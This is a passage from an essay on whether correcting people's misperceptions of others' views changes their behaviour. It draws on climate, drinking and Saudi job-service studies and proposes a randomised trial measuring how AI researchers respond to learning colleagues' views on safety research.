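Većkalov, Geiger and Bartoš (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, found a similar result on a larger scale. They told some of their 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message improved people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it strengthened their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. Its effect on worry was too small to distinguish from zero.

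These two experiments are weaker evidence against norm correction than they look. If most people already hold a view but think they are alone, learning the truth should change their behavior rather than the view. Behavior is therefore the better test, but the evidence there is also mixed. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, reports on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Respondents often underestimated how many others supported climate action but overestimated how much others were doing about it. Correcting both errors would give them reasons both to do more and to do less.

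Andre and colleagues had found that Americans underestimated both other people's action and their support. Both results could be right. Andre and colleagues counted everyone who said they were trying to fight global warming, and many of those people may do less than their neighbours imagine.

### What the successes have in common

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured people's beliefs about others outside the laboratory. In nearly every experiment that tried to correct a mistaken belief, the belief moved in the intended direction. In about 40% of the studies where they could measure it, the belief moved at least halfway to the truth. Behaviour was harder to shift. Bursztyn and Yang compared the experiments by their persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of people who start doing something because of the information, out of those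 who would not otherwise have done it. For the job-matching service in Riyadh, it is

(0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Only about a third of the studies had a rate above 10%, and nearly all of those measured behaviour immediately. Studies that measured it later often found rates close to zero. These later-measuring studies also tended to be about politics, so the delay may not fully explain their low rates.

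Corrections help most when people have badly underestimated the support around them. In Riyadh, the share of men who chose the job service rose from 21% to 34% among those whose guess had been too low or exactly right, but didn't rise among those who had guessed too high. The extra donations in Andre and colleagues' experiment also came almost entirely from people who had guessed too low. The earlier decision rule predicts this pattern, since learning the truth raises p only for people who had put it too low.

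But the people in these experiments weren't, on average, convinced that they were in a minority. The average guesses in Riyadh and the United States were 63% and 61%, when the true figures were 87% and 79%. In the survey of language researchers, guesses tended to be only about 0.4 times as far from 50% as the true figures were (λ ≈ 0.4). The same pattern would produce average guesses of 65% in Riyadh and 62% in the United States, so people being unsure of others' views could account for nearly all of both gaps. Learning the true figure still changed what people did, so a correction might have some effect on AI researchers even if they are unsure of their colleagues' views rather than wrong about them. However, the Saudi men who had not seen the chart later guessed that only 44% of their neighbours agreed, so some of them probably did think they were outnumbered.

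The majority also has to favour the change. A campaign can truthfully tell AI researchers that 70% of their colleagues want safety research to have higher priority, but not that most language researchers thought an AI catastrophe plausible in 2022, because only a minority did. Researchers have also had years to discuss the subject since then. In a further Saudi survey, misperceptions were very small among men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives, and very large among men who rarely did. If AI researchers now discuss risk as often as the first group discussed women's work, their misperceptions may already be small.

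Most of the acts that changed after the corrections required little sacrifice. Men who signed their wives up for the job service gave up a $5 gift card, and the donors gave away money they had only just been offered. For a wife to get a job, an employer had to hire her and her husband had to be willing, and the effect on employment was too small to detect. For a researcher, going to a talk or signing a statement is more like signing up for the service, while changing research topic is more like getting the job, since it also depends on supervisors, funders and reviewers.

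The climate donations went up after the correction even though they were private. Some people may have been willing to do their share once they knew that others were doing theirs, or may have taken the majority's opinion as evidence that the problem was serious. Corrections might still work better for acts that other people can see, such as a wife's job outside the home or a researcher's publications, because people can't disapprove of an act they don't know about.

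### Whether people need to learn it together

Someone who learns privately that most colleagues agree with them may still have reason to keep quiet. The researcher in the decision rule speaks only if more than 40% of colleagues agree. Suppose 70% do agree, but half of them think they are outnumbered and would go along with a disapproving remark. If only the researcher learns the true figure, they can expect open support from just 35% of colleagues, which isn't enough. If everyone learns it at once and knows that the others have too, the figure is common knowledge, and all 70% can say what they think.

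Schroeder and Prentice's discussions came close to creating common knowledge, because students heard about the misperception in a room with the people they lived with. These students went on to drink less than students in the comparison groups. Better estimates of the norm can't explain the difference, because estimates of how comfortable the average student was with drinking fell just as much in the comparison groups over the term. Students who were anxious about other people's opinions drank more than average in the comparison groups, whatever they thought the norm was, but drank much like everyone else in the groups that had discussed the misperception. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had weakened the pressure to conform, which fits the idea that common knowledge matters.

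Other evidence suggests that common knowledge isn't essential. In Riyadh, each man saw the chart on his own phone while half of the room saw nothing, and the chart still affected his choice. In the drinking trials that Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed, feedback in groups worked no better than other kinds. None of these experiments gave everyone the same facts and varied only whether they knew that others had received them, so it is unknown how much, if anything, common knowledge adds.

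### How a correction can backfire

People who overestimated support for a view learn from a correction that they have fewer allies than they thought. In the decision rule, their p falls, so some of them should stop acting. The evidence that they do is weaker than one might expect. Among the Saudi men who guessed too high, the share choosing the job service fell from 31% to 28%, which could easily be chance. Andre and colleagues found a small and uncertain increase among those who guessed too high, and Bursztyn and Yang saw little sign of a backlash on average.

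In an experiment on support for carbon taxes, learning the true level of support did not change donations among people who had underestimated it, and reduced donations among people who had overestimated it. The same information made participants more willing to attend a discussion of climate policy with their peers, so one message can discourage one kind of action and encourage another.

The risk is greater when a group's guesses fall on both sides of the truth. About three quarters of the Saudi men had guessed too low or exactly right, so their gains dominated the average. If half of the men had guessed too high, and each group had reacted as it actually did, the average increase would have been under 5 points instead of 8.5. Language researchers' guesses about AI catastrophe may well have fallen on both sides too. A worried researcher who thought most AI authors put the chance of an extremely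 bad outcome at 10% or more might speak up less after learning that only 38% did.

People's behaviour can also cast doubt on what they say they want. A researcher who learns that 70% of colleagues want more safety research may look up how many of them publish any and find that few do. Respondents in the German and American surveys were in a similar position. Campaigners could leave out the publication figures, but researchers would still see how few safety papers there were whenever they opened a conference programme.

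### Surveys and open letters as corrections

AI researchers have already received several messages that resemble norm corrections. They could learn from published surveys what share of the field holds a view, and they could see which colleagues were willing to sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the July 2026 letter from company employees. Nobody withheld these messages from a random subset of researchers, so there is no control group. Nobody asked readers beforehand what they thought their colleagues believed, so it isn't clear how many had a misperception corrected, or in which direction.

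A survey gives the proportion of researchers who hold a view, but its readers don't know how many of their colleagues have read it too. A famous letter comes closer to common knowledge, because everyone knows it was in the news. But its readers learn only how many people signed, not how many declined or never saw it, so they can't tell what share of their colleagues agree with it.

When Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, they gave other researchers both an expert opinion about the danger and information about how common the concern was. The climate experiments corrected beliefs about either neighbours' views or scientists' views, which are separate for members of the public. An AI researcher's colleagues are both peers and experts, so a researcher who changed their behaviour after reading the statement could have been responding to the expert opinion or to learning that others shared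 the concern.

### A trial with conference authors

A randomised trial could separate these effects without being especially expensive. The organisers would write to recent authors at the main machine learning conferences, as was done for the 2023 survey. They would define safety research carefully, then ask each author whether it should have more priority and how likely a catastrophe is. They would also ask each author to estimate what share of the others gave each answer, and pay for accurate estimates. Andre and colleagues paid a dollar for a guess within three points of the truth.

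The computer would then show a random half of the authors the true distribution. The other half would see the results of a question unrelated to safety, such as whether the field relies too heavily on benchmarks, so that both groups received the same kind of feedback. A few weeks later, the organisers would ask everyone to guess again, to check that the correction had lasted. For a year they would record whether each author attended a safety talk at a conference, submitted a paper on safety, or signed a public statement about AI risk.

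Suppose that 10% of authors would do one of these things anyway, and that the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 15%. For the Saudi job service the persuasion rate was 11%, and a rise of this size corresponds to a rate of 5 in 90, or about 6%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With those two values unrounded, the squared term is 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or 683. The trial would need 1,366 authors in all. That is about half the number who answered the 2023 survey, and at the $50 each that the survey offered, the payments would come to about $68,000. With a response rate of 15%, the organisers would have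 to invite about 9,100 people.

A more demanding version of the trial would need a larger sample.

| Design | Authors per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 15% in one behaviour | 683 | 1,366 |
| The same, assigning whole laboratories of five authors | 820 | 1,640 |
| The same as the first, but testing all three behaviours | 911 | 1,822 |
| The same as the first, but only among the 70% who already want more safety research | 976 | 1,952 |
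| Rise from 10% to 12% in one behaviour | 3,839 | 7,678 |

Assigning whole laboratories to one group or the other would stop authors from passing the results to colleagues in the comparison group. The figure for this design assumes that members of the same laboratory behave only slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05. Testing three behaviours requires a stricter threshold for each, because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The last row shows that detecting a rise of two points would require nearly three times as many authors as answered in 2023. A trial of 1,366 people would probably miss an effect that small, so finding no effect would not rule it out.

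The row about authors who already want more safety research matters most for pluralistic ignorance, because a correction can also change the behaviour of people who never shared the majority's view. In the American experiment, the messages had the largest effect on people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. These people can't have been hiding a concern, but they may have conformed to the majority or reconsidered their views. If the trial found a rise only among authors who were unconcerned at the start, it would show that colleagues' opinions are persuasive, but it would be little evidence that a worried majority had been keeping quiet. A rise among authors who were already concerned and had underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them would be much better evidence of that.

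A third group could test the effect of common knowledge. These authors would see the same figures as the informed group, along with a truthful notice that everyone at their laboratory had received them. Three groups of 683 authors would require 2,049 people. That is enough to detect a five-point difference between the private and shared messages, but the difference could well be smaller.

Submitted papers would be the hardest outcome to interpret. A project can take more than a year, so an author who became interested in safety during the trial might have nothing to submit until after it ended. If informed authors went to more talks and signed more statements but did not submit more safety papers, the organisers should keep checking conference records for another two or three years before concluding that risks to their careers or a lack of good ideas had stopped them.
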